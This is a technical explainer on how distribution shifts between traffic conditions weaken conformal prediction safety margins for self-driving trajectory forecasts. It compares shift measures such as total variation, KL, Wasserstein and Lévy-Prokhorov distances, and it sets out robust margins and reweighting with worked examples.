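Total variation can be too pessimistic. Suppose a developer rounded the calibration errors to the nearest centimetre and left the new errors unrounded. The margin would work almost as well as before, but the total variation distance would be 1, the largest possible, because the rounded errors all fall on whole centimetres and the unrounded errors have zero probability of doing so. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) avoids this problem by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares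 only the shares of errors below each possible threshold. In one of its examples, the bound from Barber and colleagues allows coverage to fall by 2, which is useless because coverage cannot fall by more than 1. The paper's tighter bound still supports a 90 percent guarantee for large samples. In the light and dense traffic example, the two distances are equal, so using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would not help.

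All of these bounds can use the distribution of errors, which may change much less than behaviour does. Barber and colleagues note that the distance between error distributions is never larger than the distance between the full data distributions, and is often far smaller, because an error score reduces a complicated scene to one number. A developer who compared only traffic statistics could be alarmed by a shift that doesn't matter, and would need to measure forecast errors in the new conditions to know whether it does.

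The bounds are weakest at very low failure rates, where a car developer would most want them. The loss of coverage adds to the failure rate, so a total variation distance of 1 percentage point lowers a 90 percent guarantee only to 89 percent. The same distance lowers a 99.9 percent guarantee to 98.9 percent, and failures could then be 11 times as frequent as intended. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a bound that multiplies the failure rate instead, under stronger assumptions. They also acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to the old data.

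Their experiments show losses of coverage large enough to matter in practice, although none of the data concern driving. In one, they predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, aiming for 90 percent coverage. Standard conformal prediction achieved 85.2 percent, even though it could use all earlier observations at each step. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which makes the cases exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent, so the order of the data accounts for almost all of the loss. Most of the loss came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and coverage then was lower than the overall 85.2 percent.

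In another experiment, they predicted how the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on 1,957 counties elsewhere, where coverage was 74.3 percent. This experiment is closer to a company using a margin from one city in another, but we can't infer from it how much coverage would fall in traffic.

### How an average can hide poor coverage in fog

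The guarantee holds only on average across situations, so a margin can give poor protection in some conditions even when the overall data hasn't shifted.

Suppose 90 percent of the recordings come from clear weather, with a mean error of 0.5 m, and 10 percent come from fog, with a mean error of 1 m. The figures are invented, and the errors are again exponentially distributed. The calculation is the same whether the larger errors in fog come from poorer sensing or from changed behaviour.

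The margin m must satisfy 0.9 × e^(−m/0.5) + 0.1 × e^(−m/1) = 0.1, which gives about 1.26 metres. Coverage is then 92.0 percent in clear weather and 71.8 percent in fog. The average is the guaranteed 90 percent, but failures are three and a half times as frequent in fog as in clear weather.

Now change only the share of fog, and leave behaviour and sensing within each condition as they were:

| Share of cases in fog | Overall coverage with the 1.26 m margin |
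|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% |
| 10% (as in the recordings) | 90.0% |
| 30% | 85.9% |
| 50% | 81.9% |
| 100% | 71.8% |

This is a covariate shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar two-group example to explain why ordinary calibration fails. The group with small errors is over-represented in the old data, which lowers the margin.

The bottom row is less extreme than it looks. Fog accounts for one encounter in ten over the year, but it comes in spells, so a fleet may drive in nothing else for a whole morning. Coverage during those hours is 71.8 percent. A company that checked its annual average would still find 90 percent and might conclude that the margin was working.

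Recalibrating to the new mix does not solve the problem either. If half of all cases are in fog, a margin of about 1.77 m restores 90 percent coverage overall, but it covers only 82.9 percent of cases in fog. In clear weather it covers 97.1 percent, which makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Covering 90 percent of cases in each condition would require separate margins of 1.15 m in clear weather and 2.30 m in fog.

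If a margin achieved 90 percent coverage in clear weather and 90 percent in fog, no change in the share of fog could take its overall coverage below 90 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the general point that coverage within every condition implies coverage under every covariate shift. Coverage within every condition does not protect against a concept shift, such as drivers starting to behave differently in fog than they did when the data was recorded.

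A developer can calibrate separately for a few broad conditions, given enough recordings of each, but can't keep dividing them into ever finer ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if situations vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90 percent coverage in every exact situation, for every possible distribution, must return an infinitely large region at least 90 percent of the time. A finite set of recordings cannot rule out a very rare situation in which people do something entirely different, so the method has to allow for any behavior. Real traffic is presumably more regular than this, but a developer who relies on that regularity assumes something that the basic conformal guarantee does not require.

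Binny and Dixit note that the guarantee, read strictly, also requires fresh calibration data for every new case, but in practice a developer collects one set and uses it for all future cases. If that set happens to contain unusually small errors, the margin is too small every time.

### Coverage and collisions

Rahaman and colleagues define coverage as every road user staying within the predicted region, and safety as keeping the true distance above a set minimum at every moment. The planner is supposed to ensure safety when coverage holds, but either can occur without the other. A fall in coverage from 90 to 80.7 percent therefore does not mean that the car hits someone in 19.3 percent of cases.

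In the earlier example, with a 0.5 m minimum gap and a 1.15 m margin, a prediction misses when the pedestrian strays more than 1.15 m from the predicted position. The pedestrian then comes too close only by straying towards the car. When the car is as close as the planner allows, the 0.5 m circle around it takes up about 35 of the 360 degrees seen from the predicted position. If errors pointed in random directions, at most one miss in ten would break the distance rule. On that assumption, the dense-traffic margin would fail in 19.3 percent of cases, but the car would come too close in fewer than 2 percent.

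However, prediction errors are probably more common in some directions than others. The error that matters most is predicting that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb when they actually step into the car's path. The calculation is therefore likely to be too optimistic for crossings, and perhaps too pessimistic for people walking along a pavement.

Replanning prevents many of the remaining conflicts, but it helps less when the error is in a near-term forecast. The car has ample time to respond if the forecast for four seconds ahead is wrong, but very little if the forecast for half a second ahead is wrong. A coverage figure that counts any miss, at any time and for any road user in the scene, gives both errors the same weight. It also counts misses for road users the car will never approach, such as someone on the far side of the junction.

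Even when a prediction holds, the car may have no safe path that it can physically follow. Binny and Dixit's planner must keep the margin while also respecting limits on the car's controls and on its state, such as its position and speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 5 m ahead, the car may predict every later movement correctly and still be unable to stop in time. The original safety theorem for Conformal MPC excludes such cases by assuming that the planner finds a permitted path at every step.

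Widening the margin makes that assumption harder to satisfy. To pass between two pedestrians, the planner needs a gap between their predicted positions of twice the minimum distance plus twice the margin, ignoring the width of the car. That gap is 3.3 m with the light-traffic margin of 1.15 m, and about 4.2 m with the 1.61 m margin that restores coverage in dense traffic, so the car can no longer use a 4 m gap. People also stand closer together in a crowd, so wide gaps are rarer in the conditions that require the wider margin.

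## How the size of a shift is measured

The total variation bound showed that a developer who can limit the size of a shift can also limit the loss of coverage. Rahaman and colleagues define a shift by a distance between the old and new distributions, which may be total variation, KL divergence or a Wasserstein distance. Which of two shifts is larger can depend on the measure, and some measures are infinite for changes that hardly matter.

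Each measure is calculated here for the example of light and dense traffic. Forecast errors again follow exponential distributions, with a mean of 0.5 m in light traffic and 0.7 m in dense traffic. In the formulas, p(x) is the old probability density at an error of x metres and q(x) is the new one.

### Measures that compare probabilities

Total variation is half the area between the two density curves:

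TV = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition based on pairing each old case with a new one. Total variation is the smallest possible share of pairs whose errors differ at all. In the example, this share is 12.3 percent, which matches the 0.123 from the earlier definition.

Total variation belongs to a family called f-divergences. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues (2019), in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*, give the general formula:

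D_f = ∫ f(q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx

The formula takes the ratio of new to old probability at each error size, passes it through a function f, and averages the result over the old distribution. The function has to be convex, meaning that it curves upward or is straight, and it has to be zero when the ratio is 1. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, and f(t) = t ln t gives Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which simplifies to:

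KL = ∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx

In the example, the logarithm of the ratio at an error of x metres is 0.571x − 0.336. Dense-traffic errors average 0.7 m, so KL divergence is 0.571 × 0.7 − 0.336, or about 0.064. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.051, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without the direction of the comparison.

KL divergence can be read as the average evidence that one new error provides about which distribution it came from. Suppose an engineer knows both distributions, starts with even odds on light or dense traffic, and sees dense-traffic errors one at a time. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of dense traffic, the engineer needs evidence totalling ln 20, or about 3.0. At 0.064 per error, that takes about 47 independent errors on average.

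A third choice, f(t) = (t − 1)², gives the chi-squared divergence, which is 0.190 in the example. Squaring the ratio makes it very sensitive to the tail. For exponentially distributed errors, it is infinite when the new mean is at least twice the old one. It is therefore infinite in the earlier fog example, where the mean error rises from 0.5 m to 1 m, although the total variation is only 0.25.

### Measures that count metres

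Wasserstein distances also pair old cases with new ones, but they count how far apart each pair is. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve. For a single number such as an error, the best pairing goes by rank: the smallest old error with the smallest new one, and so on up to the largest. If P⁻¹(u) and Q⁻¹(u) are the errors that a share u of old and new cases stay below, then:

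- Wasserstein-1: W₁ = ∫ |Q⁻¹(u) − P⁻¹(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1
- Wasserstein-2: W₂ = √( ∫ |Q⁻¹(u) − P⁻¹(u)|² du )
- Wasserstein-infinity: W∞ = the largest value of |Q⁻¹(u) − P⁻¹(u)|

In the example, every dense-traffic error is 1.4 times the light-traffic error of the same rank u, and the gap between them is 0.2 × ln(1/(1 − u)) metres. The average gap is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is exactly 0.2 m. The Wasserstein-2 distance is larger, at 0.2 × √2 or about 0.28 m, because squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight.

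Each of these gaps is the extra margin that dense traffic requires at a given coverage target, such as 46 cm at 90 percent. Wasserstein-1 is therefore the average shortfall in the margin over all coverage targets, and Wasserstein-infinity is the worst shortfall. Here the worst shortfall is infinite, because the gap grows without limit as the target approaches 100 percent.

The distance is infinite partly because the exponential curve allows errors of any size, whereas real forecasts do not miss by a kilometre. But if recorded errors replace the curve, the result depends on how many are recorded. The largest error in dense traffic exceeds the largest in light traffic by an average of 1.5 m with 1,000 errors from each, and by 2.9 m with a million from each.

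### Small changes for everyone, large changes for a few

The Lévy-Prokhorov distance combines the two approaches. Choose an allowance of ε metres and pair old and new cases so that as few pairs as possible are more than ε apart. In symbols, with the minimum taken over all pairings:

LP(ε) = min Prob(|old error − new error| > ε)

For the example, this is 0.123 × e^(−5ε). With no allowance it is 12.3 percent, the same as total variation. It falls to 7.5 percent with an allowance of 10 cm, 4.5 percent with 20 cm and 1.0 percent with 50 cm.

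Aolaritei and colleagues prove that any such shift can be built in two steps: first every case moves by up to ε, then a limited share of cases moves anywhere. In traffic, the first step could be everyone weaving slightly more in rain, and the second could be 2 percent of drivers doing something very different, such as reversing away from a flooded underpass. The people who change in the second step could all be at crossings, where errors matter most, rather than being a random sample.

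The table adds the fog example for comparison.

| Measure | Dense traffic (mean error 0.7 m) | Fog (mean error 1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.123 | 0.250 |
| KL divergence of new from old | 0.064 | 0.307 |
| Chi-squared divergence of new from old | 0.190 | infinite |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.28 m | 0.71 m |
| Wasserstein-infinity | infinite | infinite |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, 20 cm allowance | 0.045 | 0.168 |

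### What each measure misses

The f-divergences do not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. In the earlier example of pedestrians at the kerb, 5 percent step out in one city and 20 percent in another. Total variation is 0.15 and KL divergence is 0.14, whether stepping out means half a metre into the gutter or seven metres across the road. Wasserstein-1 is 0.15 times the distance, so it is about 8 cm in the first case and just over a metre in the second.

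KL and chi-squared divergence also become infinite as soon as people do something that had zero probability under the old distribution. If no pedestrians stepped out in the old distribution and one in 10,000 now does, both measures are infinite, as they would be if half of them did. Aolaritei and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. Total variation stays finite, at 0.0001, because its function f grows only in proportion to the ratio.

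Wasserstein-1 has the opposite weakness. It averages over all cases, so it can stay small while a rare and dangerous manoeuvre becomes more common. For example, adding 4 cm to every light-traffic error gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 4 cm from the original errors. Adding 4 m to one error in 100, chosen at random, and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same distance.

| Measure | Every error 4 cm larger | One error in 100 is 4 m larger |
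|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence of new from old | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| Chi-squared divergence of new from old | 0.083 | 0.298 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.04 m | 0.19 m |
| Wasserstein-infinity | 0.04 m | 1.71 m |
| Failures of the old 99.9% margin | 1.1 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 |

The first change is harmless, and the second makes failures eleven times as frequent as intended. Wasserstein-1 is the same for both, while total variation and KL divergence are larger for the harmless change. The remaining three measures are larger for the harmful one, but they overstate the effect of other changes. If one error in a million grew by 50 m, Wasserstein-infinity would be about 43 m, although a 99.9 percent margin would fail almost exactly as often as before. Chi-squared divergence is infinite for the fog example, although the coverage of a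 90 percent margin would fall only to about 68 percent.

A developer therefore has to choose a measure that suits the coverage target. Wasserstein-1 may be adequate for describing how much worse a predictor has become overall, but it is little help in judging a margin with 99.9 percent coverage.

### Scenes, trajectories or errors

The same formulas can compare whole scenes, the paths people take, or the trajectory predictor's errors, and the measured size of the shift depends heavily on which one a developer chooses. Scenes contain many details that don't affect the safety margin, such as the colour of the trees. Comparing scenes before anyone moves would also miss a pure concept shift, which shows only in what people do next.

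Rahaman and colleagues start from trajectories, the joint paths of all road users around the car. Recording ten road users for five seconds, at two positions per second each, gives 200 coordinates. An error score reduces these to one number.

As Barber and colleagues noted for total variation, this reduction can shrink the distance but can't increase it. The same is true of every f-divergence, a result known as the data processing inequality. The reason is easiest to see when two outcomes are merged into one:

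1. Let the old probabilities of the two outcomes be p₁ and p₂, and the new ones q₁ and q₂. Before merging, they contribute p₁ f(q₁/p₁) + p₂ f(q₂/p₂) to the divergence.
2. After merging, the ratio of new to old probability is (q₁ + q₂)/(p₁ + p₂). This is an average of the two original ratios, weighted by p₁ and p₂.
3. Because f is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The merged contribution is therefore no larger than the original one.

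An error score does not distinguish between trajectories that produce the same error. Suppose 30 percent of pedestrians used to veer a metre to the left of the forecast and 10 percent a metre to the right, and these shares are now reversed. The total variation distance between the old and new trajectory distributions is 0.2, but the distribution of errors and the coverage of a circular margin are unchanged.

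Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an aviation example in which the shift is much larger when measured between flight paths than between error scores. They took one simulated flight of an F-16 and added random noise to its height at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They put the total variation between the error scores at no more than 0.142, but the total variation between the complete flight paths works out at about 0.74, because small differences accumulate over roughly 105 time steps. Their method gives a useful guarantee only if the total variation is below the accepted failure rate, which was 20 percent. The distance between scores meets this condition, but a developer who knew only the distance between flight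 paths would have had no useful guarantee.

Wasserstein distances need an extra condition, because processing can increase the distance between points. Aolaritei and colleagues require the score to be Lipschitz, so a change of one unit in the trajectory changes the score by at most a fixed number of units, k. If two trajectories are within ε of each other, their scores are within kε, so the share of pairs with scores more than kε apart can't exceed the share with trajectories more than ε apart. A limit of ε on the trajectories therefore becomes a limit of kε on the scores, and the share of cases that may move any distance stays the same.

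The constant k can be large even for a simple predictor. Suppose a predictor calculates a pedestrian's velocity from two positions observed half a second apart and assumes the pedestrian keeps that velocity for five seconds. If the two observed positions move 10 cm in opposite directions, the forecast moves by 2.1 m. The pedestrian's actual final position may also move by 10 cm, so the error can change by 2.2 m, which makes k equal to 22. A neural network could have a higher constant in some rare situation, and that higher constant would then apply to every situation.

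Aolaritei and colleagues found in image classification experiments that an estimated constant gave a rather loose bound. They used k = 2 instead, which was enough to maintain coverage in their tests. This tuning is reasonable, but coverage is no longer proven, because the true constant could be greater than 2.

Comparing errors directly avoids the constant, but it makes the result specific to one predictor. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a predictor that assumes every vehicle will keep its current speed and heading. It uses nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, to forecast positions six seconds ahead. The 90th-percentile errors in the two cities were 23.9 m and 23.7 m. Traffic keeps to opposite sides of the road in these cities, so the trajectories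 must differ considerably, but this predictor does almost equally badly in both. A predictor trained on Boston traffic might show a much larger shift in its errors. A developer who retrains the predictor must therefore measure the distance again, even if traffic has not changed.

The choice of score can also change the units of the measured shift. Rahaman and colleagues divide each error by a typical error for that road user and look-ahead time, then take the largest result. A Wasserstein distance between these scores is not in metres, so a developer has to multiply it by the typical error to get a distance on the road.

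### Estimating a distance from recordings

In practice, a developer has lists of errors instead of density curves. Wasserstein-1 is easy to estimate from these lists. With 100 old errors and 100 new ones, the developer sorts each list, subtracts one from the other rank by rank, and averages the absolute differences. In the light and dense traffic example, the result would typically be within about 9 cm of the true 20 cm. With 1,000 errors of each kind, it would be within about 3 cm.

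Total variation is harder to estimate. Two lists of exact measurements share almost no values, so a direct comparison would give the maximum distance of 1. The developer has to group or smooth the data first. Zhao and colleagues smoothed the data for simulated drones whose reference speed differed slightly between the calibration and test data. They replaced each error score with a small bell curve, added the curves to obtain a density for each dataset, and computed half the area between the two densities.

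Small samples also make unchanged traffic look as if it has shifted. If a developer sorts two sets of 100 errors from identical traffic into 20 equally likely groups, the estimated total variation between the sets averages about 0.25, twice the true distance between light and dense traffic. With 1,000 errors in each set, it still averages about 0.08. Using fewer groups reduces this false distance but can hide real differences within a group.

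An estimate of KL divergence is also infinite if any group contains a new error but no old one, even if the old recordings missed such an error only by chance. Chance can hide a dangerous change too. If a manoeuvre used to occur once in 1,000 encounters and now occurs once in 100, 100 new recordings still have a 37 percent chance of not containing it.

Measuring a shift in trajectories, rather than in a single error score, can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each trajectory. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that, without strong assumptions, the error in estimating densities or their ratio may shrink only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. For some f-divergences, no estimator can improve on that rate. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data. One pedestrian's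 path, recorded as ten positions with two coordinates each, has 20 dimensions, so halving the error could take about a million times as many recordings.

Rubenstein and colleagues offer an estimator that improves with more data at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions, although the amount of data needed may still grow exponentially with that number. It requires one distribution to have a known formula and the other to be a mixture of known parts, as happens inside some neural networks that compress data. Raw traffic recordings meet neither condition. A developer could first compress the recordings with such a network, but by the data processing inequality the compressed data may show a smaller shift than the original. The estimator's own error is on the safe side, because its result is on average too large and falls towards the true value with more data.

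Wasserstein-infinity distance is difficult to estimate from a sample, even in one dimension. Long and colleagues give a formula for how far a sample may be from the distribution it came from, but the result depends on the lowest probability density in the range of possible errors. For errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 m, 1,000 recordings determine the distribution to within 9 cm with 95 percent confidence. If the density falls to 0.01 per metre somewhere in the range, that distance rises to 4.3 m. For an exponential distribution, whose density falls towards zero, the formula gives no finite distance. Long and colleagues note that developers rarely know the constants in such formulas and usually choose the distance by trial.

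Long and colleagues calibrated a margin on nuScenes vehicles driving straight and tested it on vehicles that were turning. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m, and the margin covered only 66.9 percent of the turning vehicles. These figures set only minimums for the distance between the two distributions. Total variation must be at least about 0.23, the drop in coverage from 90 percent, and Wasserstein-infinity must be at least 9.5 m, the gap between the two percentiles. One test allowed for a Wasserstein-infinity distance of 8 m, which is below that minimum, so the theorem did not apply. Average coverage still reached 91.8 percent because the method adds a separate allowance for sampling error.

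The Lévy-Prokhorov distance requires two numbers, an allowance for small changes to every case and a share of cases that may change without restriction, and many pairs may fit the same data. Aolaritei and colleagues tried a range of pairs on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, with the test cameras in different places from the calibration cameras. A curve of pairs gave 90 percent coverage, some with a larger allowance and others with a larger share of unrestricted cases. In traffic, a developer might reasonably choose a pair by judging whether small changes to all cases or large changes to a few are more likely.

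### Why an estimate comes too late

Zhao and colleagues point out that a system cannot compute a forecast's error score while the forecast is still in use, because the score depends on what happens next. The error of a five-second forecast, for example, can be computed only after the five seconds have passed, which is too late for the car to use it in deciding how much distance to keep during that time.

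An engineer also can't learn much about the distribution from one error. In the light and dense traffic example, even an engineer who knew both distributions would need about 47 independent errors to be reasonably sure that conditions had changed. If a car had one such encounter every ten seconds, collecting those errors would take almost eight minutes. In that time, the old 90 percent margin would fail about nine times instead of the intended five. An engineer who didn't know the new distribution would need many more errors to estimate it.

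A fleet can learn faster by pooling its data. Fifty cars in the same dense traffic could collect 47 errors in well under a minute. Pooling helps much less with local conditions, such as a patch of fog or a crowd leaving a stadium, because only one or two cars may encounter them. Errors from the same crowd are also likely to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors.

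A developer with enough errors from the new conditions has little need for a distance, because they can count how often the margin fails or calibrate a new one. A distance is most useful before a shift happens, as a limit on how large the shift could be. For example, a developer might measure how much last winter's fog differed from clear weather and assume that next winter's fog will differ by no more than that. The developer cannot confirm this assumption from the recordings, and it would fail if drivers changed their habits in the meantime, as many did in 2020.

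Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a setting that makes a system more cautious. They estimated it from test data only to validate their method. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation to future work. Long and colleagues list this as an open problem and add that any solution must account for the estimate's uncertainty in the guarantee.

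## Widening or updating the margin to restore coverage

A developer who expects conditions to change can widen the margin in advance so that it keeps its coverage under every shift up to a stated size. This is called a robust margin, and the stated size is its radius. Reweighting and online updating need no radius. Reweighting counts some old recordings more than others, and online updating adjusts the margin after each forecast turns out right or wrong.

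The examples continue with light traffic, where the mean forecast error is 0.5 m, and dense traffic, where it is 0.7 m. The ordinary 90 percent margin from light traffic is 1.15 m, but dense traffic requires 1.61 m for the same coverage. Unless an example gives the number of calibration cases, there are enough that sampling error is negligible.

### Raising the calibration level

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show how to protect a margin against every shift whose f-divergence from the calibration data is at most r. For KL divergence and a 90 percent target, the argument runs as follows:

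1. Take any candidate margin. Let b be the share of old errors within it and z the share of new errors within it.
2. Merge all errors into two outcomes, inside the margin and outside it. By the data processing inequality, merging cannot increase the divergence, so z ln(z/b) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − b)) ≤ r.
3. The smallest z that satisfies this inequality is the worst coverage that a shift of size r can cause.
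4. Choose b so that this worst coverage is 90 percent. The robust margin is the error that a share b of the calibration errors stay below.

The level b depends on the target, the radius and the divergence, but not on the shape of the error distribution. A computer can find b almost instantly by trial and error.

The KL divergence of dense from light traffic is 0.064. Using that as the radius gives a b of 97.4 percent and a margin of 0.5 × ln(1/0.026), or about 1.82 m. A developer with 99 calibration cases would take the 98th smallest error instead of the 90th.

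This margin is 21 cm wider than dense traffic requires and would give 92.6 percent coverage there. The extra width protects against a different shift of the same size, in which errors above 1.82 m become almost four times as common and all smaller errors slightly rarer. The radius limits the size of the shift but not its direction, so the margin has to allow for a shift that goes entirely into making the largest errors more common.

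For stricter targets, this allowance requires far more calibration cases. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* that a finite margin requires at least b/(1 − b) calibration cases. The table applies both results to the traffic example, with chi-squared divergence (0.190 here) for comparison.

| Target coverage | Margin needed in dense traffic | Robust margin, KL | Fewest cases, KL | Robust margin, chi-squared | Fewest cases, chi-squared |
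|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.61 m | 1.82 m | 38 | 1.79 m | 35 |
| 99% | 3.22 m | 6.0 m | about 160,000 | 3.82 m | about 2,100 |
| 99.9% | 4.84 m | 36 m | about 10³¹ | 6.08 m | about 190,000 |

A KL radius is therefore useless for a 99.9 percent margin in this example, although the shift is moderate. A chi-squared radius works much better because the divergence grows quickly when rare errors become much more common, so the radius limits how much they can increase. But chi-squared divergence is infinite in the earlier fog example. A KL radius still works there at the 90 percent target, giving a margin of 3.15 m when fog requires 2.30 m.

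Total variation gives the simplest rule, which is to add the radius to the target coverage, since coverage can fall by at most the radius. In the traffic example, this would mean calibrating at 90 + 12.3 = 102.3 percent, which is impossible. No finite margin suffices because a radius of 12.3 percent allows that share of errors to become arbitrarily large, and the developer has accepted only 10 percent failures.

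In the F-16 example, the radius of 0.142 is below the accepted failure rate of 20 percent, so a finite margin exists, at the 94.2 percent level. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test 50 times, each time with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights. The robust margin reached 80 percent coverage, but the ordinary one did not. With a more cautious procedure, which puts a region around each predicted height and assumes the worst height within it, even the ordinary margin reached 80 percent. Caution elsewhere in a system can therefore compensate for a modest shift, but that effect should be measured before anyone relies on it.

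A shift larger than the radius weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer chooses the 1.82 m margin to prepare for dense traffic, and the car then drives in fog, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.307. The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues still guarantees about 78 percent coverage. Actual coverage is 84 percent, compared with 68 percent under the ordinary margin.

### Adding a distance

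Suppose pedestrians in new conditions do what they did in the recordings, but up to 0.2 s later, while the forecasts stay the same. At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, each pedestrian is at most 0.3 m from where they would have been, so each forecast error grows by at most 0.3 m. Widening the margin by 0.3 m, to 1.45 m, is then enough to restore coverage.

The proof pairs each new error with the old error it grew from. Whenever the old error is within 1.15 m, the new one is within 1.45 m, so at least 90 percent of new errors are within 1.45 m. In the previous section's terms, the Wasserstein-infinity distance is at most 0.3 m. Adding 0.3 m works for any coverage target. For example, a 99.9 percent margin grows from 3.45 m to 3.75 m without extra calibration cases, whereas the KL method required an impossible number of them.

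The weakness is that the limit must hold for everyone, and it does not when traffic changes from light to dense. The 90th-percentile error then grows by 46 cm, and larger errors grow by more. A margin of 1.45 m would cover 87.4 percent of cases in dense traffic.

Some pedestrians may also turn back instead of crossing late, and 0.3 m does not begin to allow for that. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance handles this by letting a limited share of cases change without restriction. Aolaritei and colleagues derived the corresponding margin, which Long and colleagues restate. If every error may grow by ε metres and a further share s may change arbitrarily, then:

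robust margin = (calibration error at level 1 − d + s) + ε

With ε = 0.3 m and s = 2 percent, the level is 92 percent. The calibration error at that level is 1.26 m, and adding ε gives a margin of 1.56 m. A finite calibration set requires a higher level, by about 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases. As with total variation, s must be smaller than the accepted failure rate.

For the shift from light to dense traffic, the margin depends heavily on which pair of ε and s the developer uses:

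| Growth allowed for every error | Share allowed to change arbitrarily | Calibration level | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 12.3% | over 100% | infinite |
| 10 cm | 7.5% | 97.5% | 1.94 m |
| 20 cm | 4.5% | 94.5% | 1.65 m |
| 30 cm | 2.7% | 92.7% | 1.61 m |
| 50 cm | 1.0% | 91.0% | 1.70 m |

The best pair gives a margin of 1.61 m, exactly what dense traffic requires, so in this case the robust margin is no larger than necessary. That result depends on knowing the shift precisely, and a developer who knew it could compute the 1.61 m directly. Even so, a rough guess of 20 to 50 cm does better here than the KL method with the exact radius.

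### The link to robust optimization

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, a method from operations research, also adds a distance to a percentile. It optimizes for the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. Long and colleagues show that conformal prediction and robust optimization correct the same percentile of the recorded errors, the first by moving to a higher percentile and the second by adding metres to the original one.

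Either correction can also guard against an unrepresentative calibration set, which is a risk even without a shift. In an image recognition test with 1,000 calibration cases, the ordinary method averaged 90.1 percent coverage over many calibration sets, but only 55 percent of the sets gave at least 90 percent coverage. To be 95 percent confident that a particular set gives 90 percent coverage, a developer needs at least 29 cases, compared with 9 for the ordinary method. For 99.9 percent coverage, the minimum rises from 999 to 2,995.

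Which correction is smaller depends on the tail of the error distribution. When large errors are rare and far apart in size, moving up a few percentiles can add a lot to the margin. Long and colleagues simulated exponentially distributed errors with 1,000 calibration cases. When their results are scaled to light traffic, their simplest conformal correction gives a margin of 1.40 m and an added distance gives 1.24 m, while the true 90th percentile is 1.15 m.

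This comparison favours robust optimization too much. The researchers tuned its added distance until it performed well, so that distance carries no guarantee. Their most exact conformal correction also comes to about 1.24 m, and it does carry a guarantee. Conformal prediction therefore seems the better way to deal with limited data, as the researchers also conclude. Robust optimization seems useful as a fallback when there are too few recordings for any finite conformal margin. For a shift in conditions, the two approaches add the same ε.

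### Reweighting the old recordings

If only the mix of situations changes, the old recordings already contain the right behaviour in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) adapted conformal prediction to this case, which Cauchois and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own method. The procedure is:

1. For each situation, divide its frequency in the new conditions by its frequency in the recordings. The result is the weight of every calibration case in that situation.
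2. Give the new case its own weight and treat its error as infinitely large, because nobody knows it yet.
3. Sort the errors and add up the weights, starting from the smallest error. The margin is the error at which the sum reaches 90 percent of the total.

Suppose a developer has 900 recordings from clear weather and 100 from fog, and half of all new cases will be in fog. Each fog recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear one gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. With the earlier error distributions, this weighting raises the margin from 1.26 m to the 1.77 m that this mix requires, without adding any allowance for a worst case.

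Reweighting makes the margin less precise, because a few heavily weighted recordings now dominate the result. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. If a car detects that it is in fog, it should give the clear recordings no weight, and the margin is then based on 100 cases. Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. With fewer than nine fog recordings, the infinite error in step 2 carries more than 10 percent of the weight, so the margin is infinite.

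The developer must also know the weights. This is easy when "situation" means fog or clear weather, because the developer only has to count how often each occurs. But a pedestrian's behaviour may depend on the speeds and positions of everyone nearby, and it is far harder to estimate how much more common each combination of these has become. Cauchois and colleagues think reweighting is probably impossible when situations have many dimensions. Using a few condition variables avoids this difficulty, but it works only if nothing else that affects behaviour has changed.

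Reweighting does not help when people behave differently in the same situation. In the earlier example, more pedestrians at the kerb step out in the new city. If kerb scenes are equally common in both cities, every weight is 1, so reweighting leaves the margin unchanged and coverage still falls from 95 to 80 percent. Giving kerb scenes more weight would not help either, because 95 percent of the pedestrians in those recordings still wait.

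Cauchois and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Jordan's argument that pure covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift, especially when unrecorded factors influence the outcome. The speeding that persisted after the 2020 lockdowns suggests that such factors affect traffic too.

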